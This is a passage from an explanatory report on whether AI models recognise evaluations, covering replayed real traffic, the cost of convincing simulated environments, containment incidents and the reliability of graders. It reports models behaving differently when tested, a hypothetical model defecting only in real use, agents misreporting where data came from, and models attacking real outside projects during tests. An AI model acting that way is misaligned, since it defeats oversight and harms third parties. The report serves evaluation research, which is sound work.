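|---|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the transcript as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
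| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

In the guessing game with a fair coin, these answers would be right about 97% of the time for conventional tests and about 50% for replayed conversations. Some real conversations count as tests because users try out the model's abilities or ask for help with school assignments.

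The first row is also relevant to deployment awareness, the ability to recognise real use. A hypothetical misaligned system that judged transcripts as GPT-5.2 did, and defected only when it thought an episode was real, would have defected in about 0.01% of episodes in OpenAI's tests for scheming and about 95% in real use. In replayed conversations it would have defected almost exactly as often as in real use, so a handful of them would probably have exposed it.

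Tests of coding agents are harder to make realistic than tests of single chat replies, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' replies for work that OpenAI's employees had done with Codex, the company's coding agent. A judging model compared the real and simulated versions and tried to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

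OpenAI repeated the exercise before releasing Astra, with 54,218 internal Codex tasks. This time the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 42.6% of pairs. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives more weight to the side-by-side result because the original traffic came from a mix of models. Astra may mention tests more often than those models do, even in real work. Checking this would require Astra's own rate in real use, which the comparison did not include.

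Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute summarised logs of the institute's own coding work, then had a model re-create each job from its summary by playing the user and the tools. When they showed models a simulated transcript and a real one, most did worse than chance at picking the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. But models could still tell sabotage scenarios run in the same simulation from the real logs.

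Souly and colleagues conclude that a realistic environment solves only part of the problem, because a task that is much rarer in real use than in tests can still make a model suspect it is being tested. The high-stakes situations that alignment tests are meant to cover are usually much rarer in real use.

Tests made from ordinary requests are therefore the hardest for models to tell from real use. The hardest of all is the next reply in a chat, followed by everyday coding work for which the evaluator can restore the original files. Benchmarks and staged high-stakes scenarios are the easiest to recognise as tests. Agentic tasks vary. Needham and colleagues found them easier to recognise than chats, but the replayed Codex tasks were nearly indistinguishable from real use, so a task's source appears to matter more than whether it involves tools.

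Replayed conversations that current models mistake for real use may not fool later models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that each generation of models recognises tests better than the last, and that inconsistent tool replies can reveal simulations based on real conversations.

### Did the replays predict real behaviour?

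Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, they committed to forecasts for the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model came out. They compared the replays with OpenAI's usual alternative, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

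A forecast of no change was harder to beat. The replays were more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and their average accuracy by the team's chosen measure was no higher. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed substantially, the replays did better in eight. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of GPT-5.2, so there were few chances for the method to outperform a forecast of no change.

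The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the real one. They estimate that without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A replay can therefore change a model's behaviour without looking like a test.

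Sample size also limits what the method can detect. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. The method also relies on data that outsiders don't have. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Williams and colleagues still consider the results informative enough for an outside audit of a chat system.

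### What recognition changes

A model can recognise every test and still behave as it would in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Measuring this influence requires changing whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

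peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this by adding one sentence to the instructions of a test that contained a tempting shortcut. The sentence told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the shortcut in 34% of runs, and with the sentence it did so in 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment. They do suggest that one model can respond strongly to the information while its immediate predecessor hardly responds at all.

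In a larger experiment, researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy (Fadelli, *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*). They compared how often each model followed the rule when told that somebody might monitor its answers and when told that nobody would. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة*, the average difference ranged from 5.1 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B to 49.5 for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, with no direct link to model size. Answers from models with large gaps often cited possible retraining as a reason to follow the rule. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, most of the models were small or old by 2026 standards, and some of the gaps depended on how the researchers presented the instructions and ordered the options.

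According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic instead suppressed the model's internal representations linked to tests and monitoring. The model then cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Its misalignment rates stayed below those of two earlier Claude models without any suppression. The summary also describes a positive correlation between awareness and misaligned behaviour across six such interventions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that awareness simply makes a model behave better.

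Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. According to Infobae, a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, on which OpenAI relies, compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real Codex use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0–83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6–23.5% of the real cases.

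The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen did not assign these beliefs, so the runs may have differed in other ways. They also describe their matching of test and real cases as approximate.

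Astra's results show how hard it is to interpret a test without such an experiment. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted a second, unauthorised target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Astra probably recognised the test, since it reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs. OpenAI interprets most of that reasoning as being about whether the problem was intentionally impossible, not about the planted target.

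Across all the replayed Codex tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer. Stated awareness of being tested is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though awareness that neither model put into words could still affect it.

The UK AI Security Institute faced the opposite problem, because Astra misbehaved in its test. The institute simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in two of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it was sometimes right about the flaws it pointed to in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes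 that nothing is real, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

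## What it costs to simulate a task convincingly

OpenAI could make replayed coding jobs look real because it still had the original files and tool outputs. An evaluator without such records has to invent them. The cost of doing so depends on entanglement, which is how much of its surroundings a system sees while it works.

### Actual and minimum entanglement

Someone who wants an AI system to help them win a game of chess could build a humanoid robot that sits at the board, watches through cameras and moves the pieces. A system's actual entanglement is the information it receives about its surroundings while doing a task in a particular way. For the robot, this includes the opponent's face, the furniture and the weight of each piece.

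A program needs very little information to play chess. A fixed black-and-white camera above the board could supply it, or a person could type in the opponent's moves. The person could even reset the program after every turn and enter only the current position, leaving it no record of earlier moves. A position takes fewer than 250 bits to write down, while a photograph of the board contains millions. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which takes about 237 bits to record, and a few more bits record whose turn it is and which special moves remain legal.

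The person can still withhold a little more information. Once neither side can castle, for example, a position and its mirror image call for mirrored moves, so the person can withhold one bit by not revealing which of the two is on the board. But there is a limit to this, because nobody can advise on a position without knowing what it is. Minimum entanglement is the least information a system needs to do the task to a given standard.

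An evaluator would have to fake a room and an opponent to test the robot, but can test the program by typing in a position. Actual entanglement determines what a test has to imitate. An overseer could reduce this by giving the system less to interact with in real use as well, but only down to the minimum entanglement.

The minimum detail needed depends on how accurate the answer must be. An exact total for 20 expenses requires 20 exact amounts. If an error of up to $1,000 is acceptable, the person asking can round each amount to the nearest $100, because each of the 20 amounts is then off by at most $50.

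It also belongs to a class of tasks rather than a single case. For any one client of the tax firm, a slip of paper with the right tax bill on it would "solve" the task without any information about the client, but it would be useless for the next client. The question makes sense only when the system has to handle any client the firm might have.

The firm also can't remove entanglement by moving the boundary of the system. It could ask an AI system to write a tax program instead of preparing the returns. The AI system would then never handle a client's papers, but the program would, and it would carry any fault or harmful behaviour the AI system had built into it. The firm would have to test the program on client files, which brings back the original cost. Splitting the work among several systems has a similar limit, since whoever divides the job and reassembles the parts may need to know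 nearly everything about it.

Comparisons of minimum entanglement also have to hold the amount of computation fixed. Otherwise, a chess player could avoid revealing the position by asking for a table of the best move in every possible position, even though computing that table is vastly harder than finding one move.

A more capable system often needs less information because it already knows more. An assistant that has learned the tax code, for example, does not need a copy of it. Minimum entanglement therefore tends to fall as models improve. But actual entanglement is rising, according to *The Argument*, because developers give their systems longer contexts, more tools and live access to information. Unless overseers restrict that access, realistic tests will become more expensive as actual entanglement rises.

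### Which details a test can leave out

A person who wants holiday tips might name a country, a month and a liking for hiking. Knowing their budget and fitness would improve the tips, but the tips are useful without those details. Real users leave out the same details, so a short test request looks normal, and it costs almost nothing to write.

Omissions matter more in a tax return. If the evaluator leaves out one invoice, the result is wrong. A client who wants a correct return has every reason to supply that invoice, so a file with too little in it to do the job is odd. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a similar point about the closed environments in which the institute runs agents. It warns that removing as much detail as possible may not help, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test.

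Driving adds a time limit. A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres a second. If its computer receives one picture of the road per second, another car can pull into its path between pictures, and the computer can't react until the next one arrives, however well it interprets them. With ten pictures a second, the car moves only three metres between them. A simulator has to produce convincing pictures at that rate and change them according to how the car steers.

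The contrast isn't perfectly sharp, since a car can cope with one blurred picture and a rough tax estimate is good enough for a household budget. An evaluator needs to know whether the task depends on the details that are expensive to invent.

### The entanglement conjecture

*The Argument* conjectures that building a consistent fake environment is fundamentally harder than finding a flaw in one. The reasoning rests on four premises:

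1. Many complex tasks require a lot of information about the world.
2. A test of such a task has to supply that information.
3. Facts that the evaluator invents have to agree with one another and with what the system already knows.
4. The effort of keeping them in agreement grows faster than the number of facts.

The need for information is most plausible for work such as managing a company or planning a medical research programme, but a hard task does not always need much of it. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, takes a few lines to state, and a system could work on it without knowing the date.

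The evaluator can copy the information from real work or make it up. Copying avoids most inconsistencies, which is why the replayed conversations did so well. But there is no real work to copy when the evaluator wants to know how a system would act in a situation that has never occurred.

Invented facts have to be consistent with one another. If the tax firm's imaginary bakery sold 200,000 loaves last year, each made with half a kilogram of flour, it must have used about 100 tonnes of flour. The invoices, the size of the storeroom and the number of deliveries all have to fit that figure. Vojta adds, in *If this were a test, how much would it cost*, that the evaluator has even less freedom when the task involves real companies, people and events, because the system may know about them from its training.

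The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of facts. Ten facts form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form nearly half a million. Three facts can also conflict, as when a price, a quantity and a total each look plausible but the total isn't the price times the quantity. Vojta compares the evaluator to a fiction writer, who must keep track of everything, while a reader needs to notice only one plot hole.

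A larger file also requires more care with each fact. Suppose the evaluator wants a 90% chance that a file contains no noticeable flaw, and flaws occur independently. The flaw rate can then be at most about one in 475 facts for a file of 50 facts, and about one in 47,500 for a file of 5,000. If greater care raises the cost per fact, the larger file will cost more than 100 times as much as the smaller one.

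But counting pairs exaggerates the work when many facts come from one source. The evaluator could invent the bakery's 5,000 sales and purchases and let ordinary accounting software produce the ledger and annual accounts from them, so the totals would agree automatically. The software helps much less with connections that nobody has written into it, such as the drop in sales that should follow when a festival closes the street outside the bakery for a weekend. Whether the effort grows faster than the number of facts depends on how many of these connections an evaluator can turn into rules.

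### What nobody has proved

The conjecture doesn't yet have a precise form. *Open Problems* describes an attempt to define minimum entanglement using the mutual information between a task's solution and the state of the environment, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The resulting definitions either let in trivial cases or depended too much on one mathematical framework to capture the idea.

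Counting bits does not work either, because most of the bits in a video of a chess game may describe the table. The control theory approach of asking whether a car can reach its destination safely at all also fails, because even a car without cameras would pass. Some sequence of steering commands would take it safely across town, but the car has no way to find that sequence.

Without a definition, no one can prove a lower bound, meaning a minimum cost that applies to every convincing test. Under the bound sought in *Open Problems*, testing a task with minimum entanglement E would cost at least f(E), where f eventually grows faster than any fixed power of E.

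The intuition behind the conjecture resembles a familiar contrast in computer science between checking a contradiction, which is quick once someone has found it, and finding a scenario that satisfies many constraints at once, which can take a very long search. However, an evaluator who starts from a solution doesn't have to search. For example, a publisher can make a sudoku by filling in a valid grid and removing numbers, which is far easier than solving the finished puzzle.

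Computer scientists call this planting a solution, and it is the most promising source of counterexamples. In the planted clique problem, someone takes a large random network of acquaintances and secretly adds links so that everyone in a chosen group knows everyone else in it, which takes almost no effort. If the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people in the network, no known efficient method can find it, or even reliably tell the altered network from an untouched one. A group much larger than that square root is easy to find because its members have unusually many acquaintances.

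Small groups are easy to plant in the network and hard to detect, the reverse of what the conjecture claims for complex tasks. But the network is random, and nothing in it has to match the outside world. According to *Open Problems*, the central question is whether real-world constraints, such as dates that must match news and markets, make planting hard. *The Argument* accepts that the conjecture is wrong if similar techniques can produce consistent environments cheaply.

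### A fake internet one week ahead

*Open Problems* proposes an experiment that could measure the difficulty without waiting for a proof. An AI agent makes web queries, which in real use would return live websites. In the test, a program intercepts each query and alters the reply to try to convince the agent that today's date is a week later than it is. The program can't copy next week's news because it doesn't exist yet.

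The proposal sets four levels of difficulty:

| What the agent can reach | What the program has to fake |
|---|---|
| One software project's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code | Changes to the code, reported problems, results of automatic checks |
| A list of approved websites | Agreement between the sites |
| A company's internal systems | Ongoing projects and relations between colleagues |
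| The whole internet | News, markets, social media, software versions |

The simplest baseline program would return the present internet unchanged. Others would use a language model to rewrite pages for the later date, return error messages for sites that are hard to fake, or generate every page from scratch. Each program would face the increasingly suspicious observers described earlier. If the conjecture is right, the last two levels in the table will be much harder than the first two.

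Some websites publish dated records with the equivalent of a cryptographic signature, which Vojta considers essentially impossible to fake. This limits how convincingly an evaluator can simulate the internet. The evaluator could block those sites, but would then have to block them in real use too, so that the block doesn't reveal the test.

In February 2026 *Open Problems* described the experiment as sketched but not implemented, and no results appear to have come out since. The nearest existing systems move the date back instead. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that removes everything published after a chosen date from the live web, so that researchers can ask an agent to forecast events that have already happened. Checking one date per page was not enough, because a page of share prices keeps its address and original date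 while new prices appear on it, and newspapers add outcomes to old articles. The filter therefore uses a language model to look for such leaks. It doesn't have to invent anything, though, and the conjecture is that invention accounts for most of the cost.

### Cheaper ways to build a test

The cost of a realistic test depends heavily on who runs it. To test whether a model would sabotage the development of new AI systems, an academic would have to fabricate a whole laboratory, while a company that already uses the model for this work has the data and the setting. The academic could still cheaply test whether the model gives bad advice on grant proposals. Vojta uses this example to argue that people should test AI systems on things they themselves do.

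An evaluator who replays real work has to remove signs that it is already finished. For a grant proposal, these include the confirmation email and the status page on the funder's website. This is manageable for one proposal, but harder for a year of correspondence inside a large organisation, where messages mention outcomes throughout. Replays are also limited to the kinds of work that have been done before. A tax firm, for example, has no past case to replay for a law that Parliament passed last week.

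An evaluator can also copy the software that people use. *TimeWarp* (2026) describes a closed set of three websites (a wiki, a news site and a shop), each in several designs. An agent can search for and compare products there without reaching a real shop. The different designs help test whether an agent copes with a redesigned page, but the three sites represent only a very small part of the web.

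The main obstacle to larger copies has been labour. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) reports that experts often need weeks to set up one professional program with suitable data. Most of the earlier interactive collections it lists contain between one and 20 programs. The paper's own collection, which was built by automating the setup, has 200 programs, from medical imaging to accounting, and more than 10,000 tasks.

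One AI agent installs a program, looks for real data to put in it and collects screenshots as evidence that everything works. A separate agent inspects the evidence and reports faults for the first to correct. The agents also keep notes on what went wrong, which speeds up work on later programs. A strong model then writes about five example tasks per program, and a cheaper one writes about 75 more in the same style. In a trial with ten programs, 88.9% of the tasks written from examples started in the state their instructions described, compared with 55.2% of those written without them.

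This is the best evidence so far that the price of test environments can fall sharply. It is less direct evidence about the conjecture, which is about the cost of adding facts to one environment. Two hundred separate programs don't have to be consistent with one another the way a single office's email, calendar and accounts do.

Aggarwal and colleagues identified about 16,600 programs that people use at work, but only about 3,400 met their conditions for a closed environment. The rest needed an online account, a paid licence or special hardware, or had no graphical interface. Where possible, the team substituted a similar program. For the tax firm, an AI might practise on free accounting software but have no access to the bank's website or the tax authority's portal.

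Without supervision, the agents also took shortcuts, often filling programs with placeholder data. In OpenELIS, a laboratory program, an agent wrote the patient records itself but claimed in its comments that they came from international health authorities. When the same model checked the records, it accepted them as realistic, but a different model caught the problem. The audits test whether a program works and contains suitable data, not whether a system would mistake the finished environment for a real workplace. Testing that would require a side-by-side comparison like the one OpenAI made with its coding jobs.

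Running the tests also costs money. On the longest tasks, with no spending limit, one attempt cost about $16 with Gemini 3 Flash and $18 with GPT-5.4. A thousand attempts, the number in the tax firm's example, would cost $16,000 to $18,000.

#### Inventing only what the system looks at

An evaluator may not need to build the whole simulated environment in advance. A reader commenting on Vojta's essay suggested generating it on demand and rewinding the episode whenever the system notices a contradiction. The cost would then depend on how much of the environment the system examines.

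Software for this already exists in computer security. *AgentSnare* (2026) describes a decoy that occupies AI agents attacking a website. When an agent looks at a new part of the decoy, a language model proposes what the agent should find there. The software checks the proposal and records new facts in a ledger. If the agent returns, the software answers from the ledger without calling the language model, so files stay where they were and changes persist.

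The ledger keeps the decoy from contradicting itself, but can't guarantee that it matches the outside world. *False Prophets* (2026) examines language models that predict what a program would do instead of running it. These models can't reliably supply outside facts, such as the current time. Including the time in the instructions doesn't help, because it is out of date when the program would run. A model may also base its prediction on a program's name and general structure instead of its code. For example, it may predict that a familiar search routine will report a missing item when an error in the code would make the routine run forever.

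A commenter replying in the same discussion doubts that rewinding would take little work in complex situations. A capable system would often notice flaws, and some would involve much earlier events, so the evaluator would have to discard long stretches of the episode. Sometimes the system would become suspicious without revealing why. Building part of the environment properly might then take less work than repairing it repeatedly.

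The developers of a simulated space habitat made several rounds of such repairs. According to *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), early agents inferred that the habitat was a simulation, partly from placeholder names and sensor labels that belonged to a known simulator. The researchers replaced these and made the clock advance with each action. Afterwards, agents mentioned simulation in only three of the 672 episodes analysed, and they never claimed to be in one. The researchers caution that they still cannot guarantee that an agent believes the habitat is real.

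#### Testing later on old data

Some information becomes easier to get with time. An evaluator in 2032 could test a 2026 model on records from 2026, with that year's news complete and better tools for building environments. *FutureSim* (2026) uses a similar idea on a small scale. It releases dated news articles to an agent day by day and blocks the live web, so the agent can make forecasts and revise them as events unfold. The news is consistent because it really happened, but the agent can only read it. If the agent asks a question that nobody asked at the time, the old records contain no reply, as with the missing receipt.

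The model also has to be old, or at least have no training data from the intervening years, because a newer model's training data may include how the events turned out. The results also come too late to help an overseer decide whether to allow the system in the first place. A test in 2032 may show that a model that has handled tax returns since 2026 would misbehave under some conditions, but by then clients will have relied on it for six years.

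Testing can remain practical even as its costs rise. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a discussion of how researchers measure AI progress, one speaker accepts that benchmarks are becoming more expensive but thinks the value of their results may keep pace. A company about to trust an AI system with its accounts can justify a larger test budget than a hobbyist can. The entanglement conjecture undermines this argument only if the cost of realism grows faster than the value of the work. Some tests also burden people who never agreed to them.

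### When a realistic test reaches real people

An evaluator can avoid simulating the internet by giving the system access to the real one. In 2026 several organisations found that models under test had used such access, or access they were never meant to have, to act against outsiders. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, discuss a case at AISI and point to others at four AI developers:

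- At AISI, models attempting a cybersecurity exercise in July took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, which shows the risk of buying realism with open internet access.
- Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, so a mistake in the set-up can defeat containment even when nobody has chosen to take that risk.
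- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, and a failure of containment thus reached a company that had no part in the test.
- Meta reported an incident in a misconfigured third-party evaluation of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, which means that a developer who hands over testing also relies on somebody else's containment.
- Google said in September that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems, a further sign that containment is not a problem for one developer alone.

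At AISI, the actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that no model escaped from its closed environment. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and the models needed to download tools. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, but a maintainer rejected it. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it.

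The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can stop a run in progress. These measures make tests more expensive, and the network controls may also make the environment less like the one an attacker would work in.

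For the follow-up investigation, the institute moved to a closed environment, where no action could reach the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises in which a model could attack somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such a target in 60% of runs, so the simulation reproduced the kind of behaviour seen in the incident. The model mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs.

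The same simulation was safe enough to use with every model, but it was much less informative about GPT-6 Astra. Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs but stated in 89% that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol stated this in 24% of runs and the other models in less than 10%. In a separate reconstruction of the original incident, Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of the main analysis because it recognised the simulation too often.

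The reconstruction gives strong evidence that knowing which people are real is not enough to make a system safe to test with weaker containment. During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the real maintainer as simulated. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

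Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's output states that nothing is real. Evaluators who follow this advice can use harmful behaviour in a closed, imperfect simulation as grounds to reject a system, but its absence is weak grounds for approval. They would still need to allow for false alarms, because models can behave worse in a test than in real work.

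## What it means for a result to be evaluated reliably

Even a realistic test needs a grader, and graders sometimes pass bad results or reject good ones. Sensitivity is the share of bad results that the grader catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of good results that it rejects.

Suppose the tax firm's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and an unsound system gets one return in 100 wrong. In 1,000 test returns, the grader catches nine of the ten wrong ones but flags about 50 correct ones, so only about 15% of the flagged returns are wrong.

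The firm can no longer reject every system that gets a flag, because even a sound system would get about 50 in 1,000 tests. It has to compare totals instead, and an unsound system would get about 59. Each total typically varies by about seven by chance, so 1,000 tests barely separate the two systems. With 10,000 tests, the totals are about 500 and 585 and vary by a little over 20, so the firm can usually tell the systems apart. If the grader flagged good and bad returns equally often, no number of tests would distinguish the systems.

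To measure these rates, the firm has to know which returns are really bad. Where nobody knows, evaluators often measure how much graders agree. Low agreement shows that some graders are wrong, but high agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since two accountants who learned the same mistaken rule will agree every time they apply it.

A grade is valid if it measures what the overseer cares about, which is a separate matter from whether it is consistent. A program that adds up the figures on a tax return gives the same result every time and catches almost every wrong sum, but it doesn't catch invented expenses. Its error rate therefore means little unless the firm also states which fault the program is meant to catch.

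### Programs

A program can check thousands of results quickly and by the same rule, but it checks only the conditions that somebody wrote down in advance. In an essay on checking software, Keles doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system.

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, relies on such tests. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch to the code. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests for the fix and breaks none of the tests for the rest of the code. The system never sees the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

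Many of the 500 were still flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

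In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it takes. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 26 problems, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. One problem's description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other seven problems had various flaws.

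OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Epoch AI had been confident that the share was between 5% and 10%. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

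The false alarms also gave an advantage to systems that had seen the original fix, which could pass tests that rejected other correct fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that rate, models fail only about 20% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least 10% of all the tasks were both broken and passed.

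A program that checks only the finished code also cannot determine where the code came from. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Tests also pass a lot of work that a project's maintainers, the people who decide what enters its code, would reject. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The tests had passed 265 of the patches, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The models' average success rate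 was about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

Five models each attempted 95 problems, and 56% of the 475 attempts passed the tests. By the maintainers' standard, about 32% of the attempts were acceptable and 68% were not. The tests rejected 44%, so a rough estimate of their sensitivity, the share of unacceptable patches they caught, is two thirds.

This estimate assumes that every patch the tests rejected really was unacceptable. METR had the maintainers review 31 rejected patches, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted rejected patches that a maintainer would have accepted. Flawed tests also reject patches that really are wrong, so a problem can have a flawed test without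 METR finding a wrongly rejected patch. METR's sample is also small.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller comparison in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that repairing them would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for a whole task.

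Whether these patches count as failures depends on what the overseer wants to know. A project with hundreds of contributors needs documentation, while a script used for one afternoon may not. METR also notes that the models had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the 2026 comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

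### Experts

An expert can notice a fault that nobody thought to list. METR's maintainers rejected patches for being badly written, breaking other code or not solving the problem at all, even though the patches had passed every test.

Experts are less consistent than programs, though. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, which may explain some of the rejections. They rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches.

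METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. This assumes maintainers are equally likely to reject a good patch whether a person or a model wrote it. METR also counted every patch that passed the tests and that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models still scored only about half as high as on the tests alone, so fussiness over details does not explain the gap.

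Experts outside programming also often disagree. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance, that take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and by models. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

If one piece is always objectively better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability a, then two experts agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 71% implies that a is about 82%. This estimate is rough because GDPval allows ties and some of the judgements are matters of taste.

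Errors of this size pull scores towards 50%. A system that really did better than the human professional on 20% of tasks would appear to do so on about 31%. If three experts made independent errors, their majority verdict would be right about 92% of the time, but experts who all favour a polished layout will make the same mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues also found it hard to hide which model had produced a piece of work, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

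Expert grading is also slow. Each comparison took over an hour, and each model had nine comparisons per task. Grading one model on all 220 tasks therefore took about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person.

### Models

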